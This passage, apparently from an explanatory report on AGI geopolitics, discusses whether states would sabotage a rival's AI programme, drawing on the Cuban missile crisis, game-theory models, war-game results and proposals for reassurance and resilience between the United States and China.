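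Kennedy's advisers did not agree that the Soviet missiles would be decisive, though. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said on the first day that they didn't change the strategic balance at all, and Kennedy remarked that the Soviets could already blow the country up. He was worried about American credibility and his own political position as well as military power. In one way this makes the example more alarming, because it shows that a president can risk nuclear war over something less than a decisive disadvantage. But Kennedy also rejected the air strike that many of his advisers wanted, partly because the air force couldn't promise to destroy every missile, and chose a blockade and a deal instead. A president facing a Chinese intelligence explosion might also look for an alternative to an attack, but a naval blockade couldn't stop software that was already running in China.

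### Models of sabotage

Some researchers have used game theory to work out what states should do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), first models the United States and China as playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They would enjoy the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each has a reason to sabotage the other, so both do. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is instead a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. Their model covers racing rather than sabotage, but the same logic applies. The table ranks one state's outcomes in each game from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

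| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This state sabotages and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both sabotage | 2 | 2 |
| This state holds back and the rival sabotages | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by sabotaging its rival, whether or not the rival sabotages it. In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it expects the rival to hold back, and sabotage otherwise. If the payoff numbers measure how much better each outcome is, as well as ranking them, the state should hold back whenever the rival is more than 50% likely to do so. The games differ only in whether a state would rather cripple a rival that holds back or leave it alone, which depends on what the state's leaders fear and want.

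Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because in many games repetition helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when both states face growing shared dangers, such as terrorists getting the technology or AI escaping control. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, concluding in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Researchers choose the payoffs in these models, so the results can show which beliefs would make sabotage rational but not whether leaders hold them.

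### What war games can show

In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the future of AI, players usually form four teams representing technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had been growing over time. They also observed that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI but didn't stop it, and made the world less stable.

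RAND has run many more games about AGI. Rich Girven reports 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players. Each run lasted two hours, and the players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, so a typical run had about 13 people. The policymakers' choices are better evidence of what a government would do than those of the researchers or executives, because a policymaker might help to write a real president's options and a researcher or executive probably wouldn't.

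In the exercise about a Chinese crash programme for AGI, Predd and colleagues left players to decide what the programme meant for national security. The players' advice depended partly on whether they expected a first-mover advantage, but also on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

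Suppose the organisers of a game instead told players that the first state with AGI would certainly be able to disarm all the others, and 80% of them chose to attack. This would be evidence of what people do once they accept the premise, but not of how many officials accept it, because the organisers supplied it. If only 10% of the people who might face the decision believed it, and none of the others would attack, the chance that a randomly chosen one would attack would be 8%. Even that might be too high, because players know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

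A better test is to change what players know about a rival's AI and see whether they behave differently. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, did something like this in 2023 with players who had national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies in a crisis, although many analysts had expected military AI to make crises less stable. This is some evidence that experienced people don't automatically treat a rival's better AI as an emergency. But the games were about military AI, not AGI, and were played before most officials had thought much about AGI.

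### Restraint, resilience and Rideout

A government might want to reduce a rival's fear of a decisive advantage, even if it thought the fear was mistaken, because that fear could lead to an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the options for preventing an attack into three groups. A state can make an attack on its AI less likely to succeed, for instance by hardening or hiding its data centres. It can threaten to retaliate, though this works poorly against a hacker or saboteur whom it can't identify. Or it can reassure the rival and offer rewards, such as access to technology, to make peace look better than attacking.

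Patell and Guest concentrate on reassurance. They want the United States to consider committing not to "trample" its adversaries, meaning not to use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gains the power to. Leaders could make public promises and hope that breaking them would damage the country's reputation. They could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, or change who controls the most dangerous capabilities. In the most ambitious version, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, the United States would take a step that made trampling very difficult or impossible.

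A commitment problem arises because a state with a decisive advantage could break its promises with few consequences. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving Beijing. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, so its good behaviour today is weak evidence of its intentions.

Patell and Guest think a rival is much easier to restrain when it is unsure. Beijing may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against China. If China's leaders gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it came true, they would see a one-in-eight chance of the United States using a decisive advantage against them. If a partly convincing American promise not to do so halved the last probability, the overall chance would fall to one in sixteen, which might be low enough to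 keep them from attacking. The promise might not have to last forever, since China could expect to catch up. Leaders who are worried but uncertain would therefore be easier to restrain than those who are fully convinced that AGI is decisive and America hostile.

The United States has accepted limits of this kind before. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to give itself the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

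Frelinger and Mueller rely less on promises in their "Rideout" strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry able to survive an attack and to develop counters to an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. If both work, China gains less by attacking American AI, and the United States has less to fear if China pulls ahead. Their aim is to give decision-makers as many options as possible however the race turns out, rather than to win it or slow it down. They take inspiration from the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

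Mazarr combines the two approaches. He thinks Washington and Beijing should formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each should also learn as much as it can about the other's progress and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. The most important part of his plan is resilience, which includes better cybersecurity, spare capacity and protection for critical infrastructure. He argues that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so that neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first.

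His approach depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, through many small advances. He argues that no single moment would then give one state the chance to dominate, and he expects leaders to be able to see this. If progress is much faster than he expects, there may be no time to build the resilience he wants. Under his plan, hiding and scattering data centres would protect them but also make it harder for a rival to tell whether a secret project was under way. A leader already considering an attack might also strike before the other state finished hardening its sites.

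Reassurance can fail even when both sides are in the same room. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise between American and Chinese teams. The Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing to fight when the Americans believed they were signalling restraint.
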